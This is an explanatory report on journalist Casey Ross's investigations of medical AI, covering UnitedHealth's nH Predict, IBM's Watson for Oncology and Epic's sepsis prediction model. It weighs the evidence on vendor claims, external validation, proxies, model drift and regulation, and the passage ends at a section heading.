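# Casey Ross on Medical AI: Hype, Secrecy and Accountability for Algorithms in Use

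## Casey Ross's reporting and the debate about present AI harms

Casey Ross is an American journalist who investigates artificial intelligence in health care for STAT, a Boston news outlet that covers medicine and the life sciences. He joined STAT in 2016 from the Cleveland Plain Dealer and had earlier worked on the Boston Globe's Spotlight investigative team. At STAT he has mainly covered IBM's Watson for Oncology (2017 and 2018), software that ranks patients for extra care (2020), the hospital models of the records company Epic (2021 and 2022) and nH Predict (2023), an algorithm that predicts how long patients will need nursing home care. A subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, the largest US health insurer, owns nH Predict. Ross and his colleague Bob Herman wrote four stories about the algorithm and were finalists for the 2024 Pulitzer Prize in investigative reporting. They exposed how UnitedHealth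 "used an unregulated algorithm to override clinicians' judgments and deny care", according to the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page.

Ross has since broadened his reporting from the algorithm to the company. Herman told the Association of Health Care Journalists (AHCJ) that the team got the idea for an eight-part series, "Health Care's Colossus", from the 2023 stories. Ross, Herman, Tara Bannow and Lizzy Lawrence published the series between July 2024 and August 2025, according to AHCJ's *How STAT News reporters investigated UnitedHealth's health care empire* (2026). Most of it covers UnitedHealth's purchases of doctors' practices and the diagnosis codes that raise what the government pays for Medicare Advantage. Medicare Advantage is the privately run, taxpayer-funded alternative to traditional Medicare, the federal insurance program for older and disabled people.

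The last part, published on August 11, 2025, examined a study in a major medical journal that had found that UnitedHealth's preferred way of covering Medicare patients gave better care than the standard one. Thirteen independent experts reviewed the manuscript for the reporters and, according to STAT (2025), concluded that the key finding was probably an artifact of a flawed method. In a summary for subscribers, STAT (2025) noted that experts also pointed to possible conflicts of interest and to UnitedHealth's restrictions on access to its internal data. The story doesn't involve an algorithm, but Ross has made the same complaint about algorithms for years, that the party that profits from a finding holds the data others would need to check it.

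In April 2025 Ross compared the memos in which Presidents Biden and Trump told federal agencies how to use AI. Both presidents asked for civil rights protections. According to Ross's summary of the story on the social network Bluesky, Trump's memo dropped the words "bias" and "diverse", which Biden's had used often. This difference in wording is weak evidence of what the agencies went on to do.

Ross reported again on UnitedHealth's own use of AI on April 6, 2026. The company plans to invest $3 billion in AI over 2026 and 2027, and its executives report a two-to-one return, according to Bloomberg Law's *UnitedHealth's $3 Billion AI Push Has Bots Calling Doctors* (2026). The newsletter announcing the story, STAT's *UnitedHealth makes a bet on AI. What does it mean for us?* (2026), gives Ross's title as chief investigative reporter and says UnitedHealth has 22,000 software engineers, more than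 80% of whom use AI to write code or build agents. According to a blog summary, Discoveries in Health Policy's *United Health Group, $3 Billion Bet on AI* (2026), the company now uses AI in claims review, billing codes, fraud detection and prior authorization, in which a doctor must ask the insurer for approval before treating. UnitedHealth responds that physicians decide medical necessity and that an internal board reviews its AI.

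### How the investigations are made

Nearly all of Ross's evidence comes from people and documents inside the institutions. The nH Predict stories began with a tip from an employee at a small nursing home, according to the Goldsmith Awards' *Denied by AI*. By the fourth story, tips were coming from the company's staff, who objected to a practice they thought unethical, according to the Online News Association's *Denied by AI*. In between, Ross and Herman collected federal records, court filings, confidential documents and internal messages, and interviewed former employees, most of them anonymously. For the later series, the team looked for retired doctors, whose careers UnitedHealth could no longer harm, and one source gave them an online cache of emails and performance figures. In June 2025, an internal UnitedHealth document reached Ross's inbox by mistake.

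In the Reynolds Center's *STAT reporters reveal how UnitedHealth's consolidation harms patients and doctors* (2025), Ross said that a core claim needs a "critical mass of sources saying the same thing" and that no important fact should depend on one person. UnitedHealth's side sent pages of legal threats before each article, but Ross says the company could never point to an inaccuracy. Ross used a different method in a 2022 experiment with MIT researchers, which tested hospital prediction models on stored patient records.

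Each kind of evidence has a limit. An internal document can prove what managers ordered, but not how the orders worked in practice. Former employees can describe that, but those who talk are probably unhappier than those who don't, and the reporters themselves advise beginners to look for people who are mad. A court record establishes what happened to a single patient, but only a fraction of refused patients ever appeal. An experiment can measure how far a model's accuracy falls under controlled conditions, but no patient's treatment depends on the experiment.

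None of this reporting establishes how often patients were harmed. In December 2023 Ross and Herman tried to learn how often physicians at NaviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary behind nH Predict, denied the cases that frontline staff had to send them. Employees said denial was by far the most common result but had no figures. The company rejected that description, then said it did not know its own denial rates. Employees in an earlier story said they did not always find out what happened to patients after discharge. To measure how many people the practice hurt, someone would have to follow a full set of patients who were denied and compare them with similar patients whose care the insurer kept paying for. Some of the missing information may come out in court, because in March 2026 a judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over internal documents in a class action that grew out of the series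 (Herman, 2026).

### Four claims and their vocabulary

Four claims recur across the investigations:

- Vendors promise more than their evidence shows.
- Companies keep their models out of reach of outside checks.
- Models fail or discriminate when they meet new patients.
- Institutions let predictions prevail over clinicians.

A **proprietary model** is a predictive program whose owner keeps its design, training data or test results secret. This secrecy hinders **external validation**, in which people other than the developer test the model on patients whose data were not used to build it. External validation is the usual way to discover a **generalization failure**, a loss of accuracy on patients, places or times unlike those the developer worked with.

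A **proxy** is a recorded quantity, such as a bill or a length of stay, that a model predicts in place of the thing that matters. Suppose a health system wants to offer extra nursing help to its sickest patients and ranks them by their predicted medical bills. Two women have equally severe heart failure. One sees a cardiologist every month, and her care costs $12,000 a year. The other lives two bus rides from the clinic and goes twice a year, so her care costs $4,000. A model could predict both bills to the dollar and still leave the second woman off the list, because her bill depends on how much care she received rather than how much she needed. Ross's 2020 investigation found evidence of racial bias in several algorithms that choose patients for extra services, according to AHCJ's *Cutting-edge coverage of artificial intelligence in medicine*.

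An **override** is a decision in which an algorithm's output prevails over the judgment of the clinicians who know the patient. Programmers often use the word for the opposite case, in which a human overrules the machine. **Present harm** means damage from AI systems already in use, as opposed to danger from more capable future ones.

### Who checks medical algorithms

No single American agency oversees AI in health care. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many programs that detect disease or guide treatment. One of them, EchoNext, predicts seven types of heart condition from an electrocardiogram, and STAT (2026) describes it as FDA-approved. Ross and Herman pointed out in March 2023 that the FDA evaluates the AI that helps a doctor find a cancer but does not review in the same way the tool that helps an insurer decide whether to pay for the treatment.

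Their account slightly overstates the oversight of clinical AI. Epic released a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in 2017, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. According to Ethics Unwrapped's *AI & Transparency*, the FDA first cleared an AI tool for detecting sepsis in 2024, and that tool came from a different company. So a clinical model could also be used in patient care without clearance if it came as part of a hospital's records software.

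The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, also regulates coverage decisions by Medicare Advantage plans. In April 2023 CMS told insurers that from 2024 they must judge medical necessity by each patient's circumstances and may not rely on software that leaves those circumstances out. Insurers may still use an algorithm to help predict a patient's length of stay, but they may not end payment based on the prediction alone, and a qualified clinician must reassess the patient first. CMS also planned to begin audits in January 2024 of companies that cover 88% of Medicare Advantage members. None of these measures requires anyone to show that the predictions are accurate.

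Accounts from 2026 describe much the same division. Ross and Herman reported in 2023 that insurers would have to disclose the inner workings of their tools. But patients and doctors often still cannot see what an algorithm did or how much a human checked, according to Discoveries in Health Policy, whose summary of Ross's April story calls regulation patchy. Brittany Trang, who writes STAT's newsletter on medical AI, told Blum in *How STAT's Brittany Trang makes sense of AI in health care* that nothing makes companies do even basic testing before they release a tool.

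Medicare has also started using AI in its own coverage decisions, through a six-state pilot program that aims to cut wasteful procedures. *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states* (Knowles, 2026) describes an 83-year-old man in Seattle with a narrowed spinal canal. Medicare refused three times to cover a steroid injection for him, and he learned only at the third refusal that AI had made the decision. This is one case, but it puts Medicare in the same position as the companies it regulates.

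### Present harms and future risks

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That November, in their third story on nH Predict, Ross and Herman mentioned technology leaders who warn that sentient AI could drive humans to extinction. They wrote that in health care, "less sophisticated technology is already threatening basic human safety".

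The two-sentence passage does not propose how governments should divide their effort. The word "sentient" also makes the other side easier to dismiss than it should be. The usual argument for extinction risk depends on AI systems becoming very capable and hard to control, whether or not they are sentient.

There is a serious case for putting present harms first, beginning with the fact that regulators can measure them. When an insurer refuses to cover care, a regulator can identify the patients and examine their charts and bills. If CMS changes a rule, it can count refusals a year later to see whether the change worked, which nobody can do for a catastrophe that hasn't happened. The number of people involved is also large, since NaviHealth managed rehabilitation care in plans with more than 15 million members. And many of the patients cannot wait. Chris Comfort, chief operating officer of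 Calvary Hospital in the Bronx, told Ross and Herman that "the appeal outlasts the beneficiary" when people with three months to live enter an appeals process that can take up to two and a half years.

Present and future harms also compete for attention, because legislators have limited time and agencies have few technical staff. A company may well prefer a hearing about hypothetical superintelligence to one about the error rate of a product it sells now. The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the AI industry's power, has continued to argue for attention to present harms. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a report for the institute, opens with a nurse who deals with at least eight kinds of AI in one night shift and can find nobody on staff with the authority to overrule the scheduling software. The nurse is a fictional composite of real nurses' experiences. Like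 much of Ross's evidence, her story illustrates what happens but doesn't show how often.

People who worry about future systems can accept nearly all of this and dispute only the claim of scarcity. They argue that governments cannot wait for documented cases before acting if a failure could be irreversible. Work on present harms and work on future risks also draw on different people, since an auditor who reads denial letters at CMS would not otherwise be testing the newest AI models for dangerous abilities. Some remedies, such as outside testing and incident reporting, address both.

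Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the crowding-out idea on the public in survey experiments published in the journal PNAS in 2025. Participants read news headlines about catastrophic risk from AI, its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but did not reduce their concern about immediate harms. This is good evidence against the fear that talk of extinction makes people care less about AI's other harms. It is weaker evidence about Congress, because a committee has to choose what to put on its calendar, while a survey respondent can easily worry about two things at once.

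Ross's own reporting suggests that the two concerns compete less than the November passage implies. Several former NaviHealth employees told him and Herman that the algorithm was useful and that the problem was how managers applied it. If they are right, the remedy is mostly insurance law and its enforcement, which research on controlling advanced AI would neither provide nor delay. The case for acting on present harms is strong enough without the claim that future risk is a distraction.

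### How others have used the stories

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and alleged harms from AI, based its *Incident 225* entry on STAT's 2018 story about Watson for Oncology. It lists two reports, but the second is another outlet's retelling of the first, so the entry has only one source. An automated classifier filed the entry under "AI system safety, failures, and limitations", a category in a taxonomy the database borrows from MIT. That category also covers AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones, so it includes both a bad cancer recommendation and the extinction scenario.

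Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching program at the University of Texas, cites Ross's 2021 and 2022 stories in its case study of Epic. The case study also draws on *AI Snake Oil*, a 2024 book by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor on what AI can and cannot do, and quotes the book's verdict that Epic had "walked back on its claims". The case study wrongly presents the sepsis model's score in an outside test as an accuracy rate, when the score measures how well the model ranks patients by risk.

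CMS proposed rules against insurers' private coverage criteria in December 2022, three months before the nH Predict series began, and Ross and Herman reported the proposal in their first story. The series therefore cannot have started the rulemaking, although the Goldsmith Awards credit it with prompting federal regulators to issue new rules. It may have affected the final text of April 2023, which includes a warning about algorithms.

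## How IBM sold Watson for Oncology before its benefits were tested

Ross's first major investigation of medical AI concerned Watson for Oncology, a program that IBM sold to hospitals to recommend treatments for individual cancer patients. IBM originally built Watson to play the television quiz show "Jeopardy!", and in 2011 it beat Ken Jennings, the show's best human player. According to *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson?* (Lohr, 2021), David Ferrucci, the scientist behind Watson, warned colleagues that it predicted quiz answers from word patterns and might fail a second-grade reading test. IBM's executives still chose health care as Watson's big commercial project, and started with cancer.

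### What IBM claimed

In early 2013 IBM announced its first commercial Watson products with the insurer WellPoint and Memorial Sloan Kettering, a leading cancer hospital in New York. Their press release, Memorial Sloan Kettering's *IBM Watson Hard At Work*, said Watson could sift through 1.5 million patient records, including outcomes, and offer doctors evidence-based treatment options within seconds.

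Ginni Rometty, then IBM's chief executive, went further at the World Economic Forum in January 2017, saying that by the end of the year Watson "will have figured out what causes 80 ..." (Kuo, 2017, *An Insight, An Idea with Ginni Rometty*). She also promised that IBM would be open about who trained its AI systems and on what data.

Later that year IBM executives made a much smaller claim to Ross and Ike Swetlitz (2017) in *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, a STAT investigation that Scientific American republished. They said that by the end of 2017 the product would advise on treating 12 cancers that make up 80% of the world's cases. Rometty's 80% probably came from this figure. But a program can advise on treating a common cancer even if no one knows what causes it.

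### How the product worked

A couple of dozen doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering decided what Watson for Oncology would recommend. They specified how to treat patients with particular characteristics. When a doctor elsewhere entered a similar patient's details, the program showed their preferred treatment in green, alternatives in orange and treatments to avoid in red. It also searched the medical literature and displayed relevant papers, but these did not determine the recommendation. The program did not learn from whether earlier patients had lived or died. In effect, it used the preferences of one hospital's doctors as a proxy for what works best.

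Ross and Swetlitz watched three of these doctors and five IBM engineers train the program on bladder cancer. The group had to decide what to recommend when a cancer persists through six rounds of chemotherapy. Tim Donahue, the surgeon, said that removing the bladder rarely cures such patients and in his experience does not lengthen their lives. The other option was more chemotherapy combined with radiation, but little evidence supported that either. "You don't know if something should be in green without evidence," said Marisa Kollmeier, the radiation oncologist. The doctors worked through many scenarios, some with strong evidence and some without, and a user who later saw a green recommendation could not tell from its color whether the evidence for it was strong.

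The papers Watson displayed to support its recommendations did not always fit the patient. Taewoo Kang, a breast cancer surgeon in South Korea, told the reporters that Watson sometimes recommended a taxane, a type of chemotherapy drug, for patients whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes. Kang normally used taxanes only when the cancer had spread there. The study Watson displayed as support concerned patients whose cancer had spread, and the program could not explain why it had recommended the drug.

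Ross and Swetlitz compared Watson to the Mechanical Turk, an 18th-century chess machine with a human player hidden inside. The comparison is a little unfair, because the Memorial Sloan Kettering doctors did their work in advance. A program that stores expert advice and delivers it quickly can also be useful. Andrew Seidman, one of Watson's lead trainers, defended the hospital's "unapologetic bias". He argued that vast experience is the next best thing to a randomized trial, and that doctors who rarely see a given cancer should be able to draw on it.

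Customers did not always know what they were buying. A doctor at Jupiter Medical Center in Florida described Watson to patients as "a worldwide consultation". The chief executive of a New Jersey hospital group believed that its database showed which treatments had worked best around the world. Deborah DiSanzo, who ran IBM's Watson Health division, told the reporters that the sheer amount of data removed any bias from the training. IBM later said she had been talking about Watson in general. Hospitals paid between $200 and $1,000 per patient for Watson products.

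### Why agreement with doctors proves little

Most of the public research on Watson for Oncology consisted of concordance studies, in which researchers run patients' cases through the program and count how often its advice matches that of the patients' own doctors. The rate of agreement was about 33% at a hospital in Copenhagen, which decided not to buy the system, and as high as 96% for some cancers elsewhere.

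Even a very high rate of agreement cannot show that patients do better. Suppose Watson agrees with a hospital's oncologists on 96 of 100 patients. Those 96 would get the same treatment with or without the program, so its advice cannot change how long they live. Any improvement has to come from the other four, and a concordance study doesn't follow them to find out whose choice was better.

A low rate is just as hard to interpret. Leif Jensen, who directs the Copenhagen center that includes the oncology department, said Watson relied too heavily on American studies. He may be right, but a 33% match would also result if Danish doctors were using outdated treatments. In some countries the disagreement had nothing to do with medical evidence. Researchers in South Korea reported that the national insurance system did not cover the treatment Watson most often recommended for breast cancer.

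Concordance does matter to a hospital that has no experts or wants to save its experts time. S.P. Somashekhar of Manipal Hospitals in India told Ross and Swetlitz that Watson matched his hospital's tumor board for the vast majority of patients. The board's 20 doctors typically study their cases for a week, and for every case they discuss, they have no time for five others. If Watson gives the same answer in seconds, those five patients could get something close to the board's opinion. This is a benefit, though Somashekhar's account does not show how patients fared.

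Ross and Swetlitz found no independent study of whether the program worked, although more than 50 hospitals already had agreements to use it. The existing studies were conference abstracts, and all but one were by paying customers, had IBM employees as co-authors, or both. IBM replied that it had presented data at professional meetings and in peer-reviewed journals. According to Yoon Sup Choi, a South Korean investor and researcher, no regulator in the United States or South Korea required a clinical trial before IBM sold the program.

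### The MD Anderson project

Reports of Watson's troubles often confuse Watson for Oncology with an earlier project at MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston. MD Anderson was using Watson to build its own adviser, the Oncology Expert Advisor. According to Ross and Swetlitz, it gave up after spending $60 million over more than three years. Lohr, citing a public audit, puts the cost at $62 million over four years.

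Lynda Chin, who led the project, told Ross and Swetlitz that Watson had trouble with the abbreviations, errors and shorthand in medical records. Watson also had too few patients to learn from, since even 10,000 people with lung cancer are not many once researchers divide them into groups that respond differently to treatment. MD Anderson made matters worse by switching to a new records system that Watson could not draw patient data from. The auditors also flagged violations of the hospital's purchasing rules under Chin's leadership.

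IBM responded that this work was separate from Watson for Oncology, which specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering had validated before release. IBM was right to separate the two. The Houston project failed partly because of management and records systems, so its failure is poor evidence about the quality of Watson for Oncology's advice. But the validation was not external, because the doctors who did it worked at the hospital that had trained the program.

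### The internal slides

In July 2018 Ross and Swetlitz obtained parts of two slide presentations that Andrew Norden, then a deputy health chief at IBM Watson Health, had given to colleagues a year earlier. IBM's specialists and customers had found "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations", according to the slides quoted in STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018).

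In the best-known example, Watson recommended chemotherapy and the drug bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding. Bevacizumab can cause fatal bleeding, and its label carries a warning against giving it to patients with serious bleeding. Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed the case came from IBM's testing of the system and that no real patient had received the advice.

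Nobody reported that Watson for Oncology had harmed a patient, and STAT stated that the documents did not mention any harm. Morris (2018) wrote in *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM's Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds* that no patients were harmed, but the slides could not establish that. The AI Incident Database lists cancer patients among those the system allegedly harmed, which the STAT story does not support either.

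Norden blamed the problems largely on how the system was trained. For each type of cancer, one or two doctors had trained it on "synthetic" cases, which were patients they had made up. There were 635 cases for lung cancer and only 106 for ovarian cancer, and nobody had consulted a statistician about how many the program needed. Some of the resulting advice departed from the widely used guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network.

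Memorial Sloan Kettering gave a reasonable defense of synthetic cases. Its doctors had started with historical patients in 2014, but cancer treatment changes quickly, and old records reflect old standards. Invented cases can reflect the newest standards and include a wider range of treatments. However, they have a serious limitation: invented patients have no outcomes, so the cases can't show whether the treatments doctors chose would work.

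This defense also doesn't justify IBM's public statements. A few months before the story, John Kelly, the IBM senior vice president responsible for Watson, claimed at a company event that the system had taken in all of Memorial Sloan Kettering's data, including "historic patients and results". At another event, he stressed that everyone involved should know what data had trained it. Rometty had promised much the same in January 2017. By that standard, IBM's description of the training was misleading, however good the synthetic cases were.

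IBM told Morris that the story was not "an accurate or timely representation". It said it had released 11 updates in the past year, some of which added national guidelines, and that its oncology and genomics products had supported the care of 84,000 patients at 230 hospitals. Those totals include more than Watson for Oncology, so they can't be compared with the 50 hospitals of 2017. Miliard's *IBM responds to recent Watson media coverage* reports that Kelly wrote in August that peer-reviewed research and feedback from users had repeatedly shown that Watson helped oncologists make better decisions. Memorial Sloan Kettering also remained enthusiastic, but by then the Wall Street Journal had reported that more than a dozen IBM partners and clients had stopped or shrunk their Watson cancer projects.

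On the day the STAT story appeared, an IBM executive told Watson Health employees that the software would start to include local treatment advice and, for the first time, data from real patients. STAT obtained a recording of the meeting, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM addresses Watson Health woes by adding regional treatment advice, STAT finds*. The changes addressed two of the main criticisms, which suggests that IBM took the criticism more seriously than its public replies implied.

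### Did Watson need a trial?

In the 2017 investigation, Norden argued that IBM should not have had to run a clinical trial before selling Watson for Oncology, since doctors accept many practices that no randomized trial supports. He said nobody has run a randomized trial of parachutes for paratroopers because their value is obvious. He thought bringing the best information to medical decisions was a "no-brainer" in the same way.

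Parachutes don't need a trial because almost everyone who falls from a plane without one dies, almost everyone with one survives, and the difference is clear within minutes. But a cancer patient whose oncologist doesn't use Watson still gets treatment from a trained specialist, so any benefit from Watson would be the difference between two plausible treatments. That difference might take years to appear and would be easy to confuse with differences between the patients. Randomized trials are most useful for effects like this. Norden's argument also depends on Watson supplying the best information, which a trial would have tested.

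The parachute comparison works best for UB Songdo Hospital in Mongolia, which had no cancer specialists. Its doctors followed Watson's suggestions nearly 100% of the time, according to Nan Chen, who managed the Watson program at a Thai hospital whose company owned most of UB Songdo. Without Watson, generalists with little or no cancer training would have chosen the treatments, so the program may well have helped these patients a great deal. But a bad recommendation would also have been most dangerous there. Memorial Sloan Kettering mainly defended Watson's safety by saying that the treating physician makes the final decision, and a generalist who accepts nearly all of Watson's suggestions is unlikely to catch a subtle mistake.

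Norden was also less confident in private than the comparison suggests. In June 2017 he told colleagues that the system as designed was unlikely to cut costs, improve quality or increase compliance with guidelines. He warned that a rigorous study could be "embarrassing at best" and could seriously damage the business. If Watson's value had been as obvious as a parachute's, a study would have carried little risk. Norden declined to discuss the slides with STAT.

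He has a point that a full randomized trial before the first sale is a lot to require for software that changes every few months. But IBM had cheaper ways to test Watson. It could have asked outside oncologists to judge the cases in which Watson and the local doctors disagreed, without telling them which answer was whose. It could also have checked every recommendation against drug warnings, which would have caught the bevacizumab error.

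### What happened to Watson Health

IBM shelved Watson for Oncology and discontinued its sister product, Watson for Genomics, at the end of 2020, according to Lohr. It had spent more than $4 billion on companies that held medical data, billing records and images. In January 2022 it agreed to sell much of what remained of Watson Health to the investment firm Francisco Partners. The list of assets in Francisco Partners (2022) does not include Watson for Oncology. The companies did not disclose the price, but Ridley, in *IBM to sell Watson Health assets to private equity firm*, put it at a reported $1 billion or more. The business is now called Merative.

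Newer systems that advise clinicians use large language models, and some of their developers have tested them on real visits. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Robert Korom and colleagues studied a tool that Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The tool checks a clinician's notes during the visit and alerts the clinician to possible mistakes. Across 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, the researchers compared clinicians who had the tool with clinicians who did not. Physicians who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it.

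This study is much better evidence than a concordance rate because it compares care with the tool to care without it. But it is not independent, since employees of Penda and OpenAI took part. Patients' reports of whether they felt better also did not differ significantly between the two groups.

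## Hospital prediction models that outsiders could hardly check

Unlike Watson for Oncology, which gave advice when a doctor entered a patient's details, Epic Systems' sepsis model runs continuously inside the hospital's records software and gives each patient a new risk score every 15 minutes. The hospital decides how high a score must be before staff get an alert. Epic sells the records software that 56% of American hospitals and health systems use, according to *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an article from IHPI, the University of Michigan's health policy institute. Hospitals want the warning because sepsis kills quickly. Each hour of delay in treatment is associated with a 4% increase in mortality, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026).

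### What the model learned to predict

To build such a model, a developer needs records of past patients, each labeled with whether the patient had sepsis and when it began. Karandeep Singh, a Michigan researcher who later tested Epic's model, told IHPI that Epic counted every case that a hospital had billed as sepsis. For the start of the illness, Epic used the time when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or lab work.

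Both are proxies. Hospitals and departments bill in different ways, and a case that no doctor recognized may never appear on a bill. The timing causes a subtler problem because the first version of the model used antibiotics as an input, as Wong, Currey and colleagues noted in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026). If a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics at 2:00, and the patient's score jumps at 2:15, the order itself could have raised the score. Counting that jump as a successful prediction gives the model credit for the doctor's work. "It's essentially trying to predict what physicians are already doing," Singh told STAT, according to Tech Brew (2021).

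### The Michigan test

Singh's team, including Andrew Wong and Erkin Otles, published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* in June 2021. They examined 38,455 hospitalizations at Michigan Medicine, the university's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019. They defined sepsis by clinical criteria, counting a diagnosis code only if the patient also had signs of inflammation and a failing organ. They also excluded scores that came after a clinician had acted.

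Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalizations. With the alert set at a score of 6, the model missed 1,709 of them, or 67%.

The researchers also calculated the model's area under the curve, or AUC, which is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The Michigan researchers found 0.63, which means that the model ranked about 37 of every 100 such pairs in the wrong order.

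A hospital also needs to know how much work the alerts will cause, which the AUC doesn't measure. The model caught 843 of the 2,552 cases. Staff would have had to check 6,971 patients to find them, because only 12% of the patients flagged were real cases. Checking the same number of patients at random would have found about 460 cases, so the model did better than chance. But clinicians gave 660 of the 843 patients antibiotics in time anyway. That left 183 whom an alert might have helped, or one for every 38 patients flagged.

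For one health system, 183 patients in less than a year is a fair number. Whether finding them justifies 7,000 interruptions depends on how staff respond to an alarm that is wrong seven times out of eight. The study looked back over stored records, so it couldn't measure their response.

Singh thought the two sides disagreed about what counts as sepsis and when it starts, and that Epic's definition was not the one that matters to patients. Singh did not accuse Epic of making calculation errors.

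### Epic's secrecy, payments and reply

In July 2021, a month after the study, Ross reported that several Epic algorithms were giving hospitals "inaccurate or irrelevant information" about seriously ill patients (quoted in an article in the AI Incident Database). Ross wrote that Epic's business goals were clashing with the need for careful, independent review. Singh argued on Twitter, in comments reprinted by Healthcare Innovation, that Epic's models deserve more scrutiny because the company both runs a "walled-garden app store" and develops its own models. A competitor with a better sepsis model may need Epic's cooperation to make it available to nurses.

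Ross also reported that Epic had paid some health systems up to $1 million under a program that rewarded them for adopting its features, including predictive models. A hospital that is paid to switch on a model has less reason to test it first. But the payments probably don't explain most of the model's spread, because a large health system takes in billions of dollars a year. The Michigan researchers attributed the spread to loose federal regulation and the ease of adding the algorithms to the records software.

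Epic disputed the study. It told Tech Brew that the researchers' scenario was hypothetical and lacked the validation and tuning hospitals need to do before using the model. It also said that each hospital can choose its own alert threshold, that customers can see the full formula, and that sepsis mortality had fallen at Prisma Health, a South Carolina hospital system that used the model.

The threshold argument addresses only part of the criticism. Raising the threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed cases, and lowering it does the reverse. Neither changes the AUC, which takes every possible threshold into account. Local tuning is a better argument, because a hospital that refits a model to its own patients can improve how well it ranks them by risk. But if the model needs that tuning, a hospital could not expect the accuracy Epic advertised when it first switched the model on.

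Epic was also right that other studies had found different results. External validations of the original model produced AUCs from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026). Some hospitals evidently got roughly what Epic promised, but a hospital could not know in advance whether it would be one of them.

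Epic's customers can see the formula, so for them, at least, the model is less secret than Ross's account might suggest. But nobody can tell how well it will work on a particular hospital's patients without running it on their records. The Michigan researchers could do that because their hospital was a customer.

The Prisma result is the most relevant evidence Epic offered because it concerns deaths, but it is hard to interpret. A hospital that adopts a sepsis model usually also trains its staff and pays more attention to sepsis, and either change could lower mortality even if the scores had no effect.

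### The 2022 overhaul

Ross reported in 2022, in a story that Ethics Unwrapped cites, that Epic was overhauling the model. Epic released version 2 that November, accepting two of its critics' main points. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the new version is trained on each hospital's own patients and on cases that meet Sepsis-3, a consensus clinical definition, whereas version 1 was trained on bills.

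Wong and Singh also took part in the first large outside test of version 2. Wong and colleagues followed 227,091 visits to four health systems and set each system's alert threshold so that the model detected 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | AUC | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Median warning before clinicians acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 13% | 7.1 hours |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 26% | 3.4 hours |
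| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 0.90 | 25% | 1.4 hours |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 0.92 | 20% | 3.2 hours |

These AUCs are in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported for version 2, and the new version beat the old one at all four systems. At Michigan an alert was right 13% of the time, hardly better than in 2021, but the alerts now caught 60% of cases instead of 33%. (The two studies defined sepsis differently, so the comparison is rough.)

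The model ranked patients best at Emory and MetroHealth, where most sepsis began in the emergency department. Such cases are easier to predict, but they leave less time for a warning. The results also exclude patients who had sepsis within their first hour and had no blood count yet, because version 2 can't score them reliably. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan.

An AUC for a whole hospital stay can also overstate how useful a model is to a nurse. A high score at any time before sepsis begins counts in the model's favor, even if it comes days earlier, while a nurse has to decide what to do about one alert now. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, version 2 had an AUC of 0.86 when the researchers judged it once per patient and 0.62 when they judged every score separately. Wong and colleagues found that staff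 would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. They did not test whether version 2 reduces deaths.

Many hospitals don't have the improvement. In August 2025 Epic said that 95 organizations, with 731 hospitals, were using version 2. More than 100 organizations were still using the original.

### How a model loses accuracy over time

All four health systems had fitted version 2 to their own past patients before they switched it on, so the test shows how the model performs when newly fitted. In a 2022 experiment with researchers at MIT, Ross had looked at what happens later. *AI Gone Astray: Technical Supplement* (2022), by Janice Yang, Ludvig Karstens, Ross and Adam Yala, describes the method.

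The team built imitations of two sepsis models, Epic's and one from a company called Dascena, rather than testing the commercial products themselves. It trained the imitations on MIMIC-IV, a public database of records from a Boston hospital, and then checked how well they predicted sepsis in later years. Some got worse. The AUC of a neural network that used the same kinds of data as Epic's model fell the most, from 0.729 to 0.525 over a decade, which left the network barely better than chance.

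The team traced much of the decline to a change in billing codes. In October 2015, American hospitals switched from ICD-9 diagnosis codes to ICD-10. The code for uncomplicated type 2 diabetes, for example, changed from 250.00 to E11.9. A model that had learned to treat 250.00 as a sign of risk would no longer find that code in anyone's record, although just as many patients had diabetes. The software would keep producing scores, and a nurse would see nothing on the screen to indicate that they had become less reliable.

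The experiment is good evidence that this kind of generalization failure can happen, but much weaker evidence about Epic's product. Epic's first sepsis model was a form of logistic regression, which is simpler than a neural network. Epic also released it after the codes changed, so it could have accounted for the new codes. A hospital can also fix this particular fault with a table that converts old codes to new ones, if someone notices it.

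### Racial bias from predicted costs

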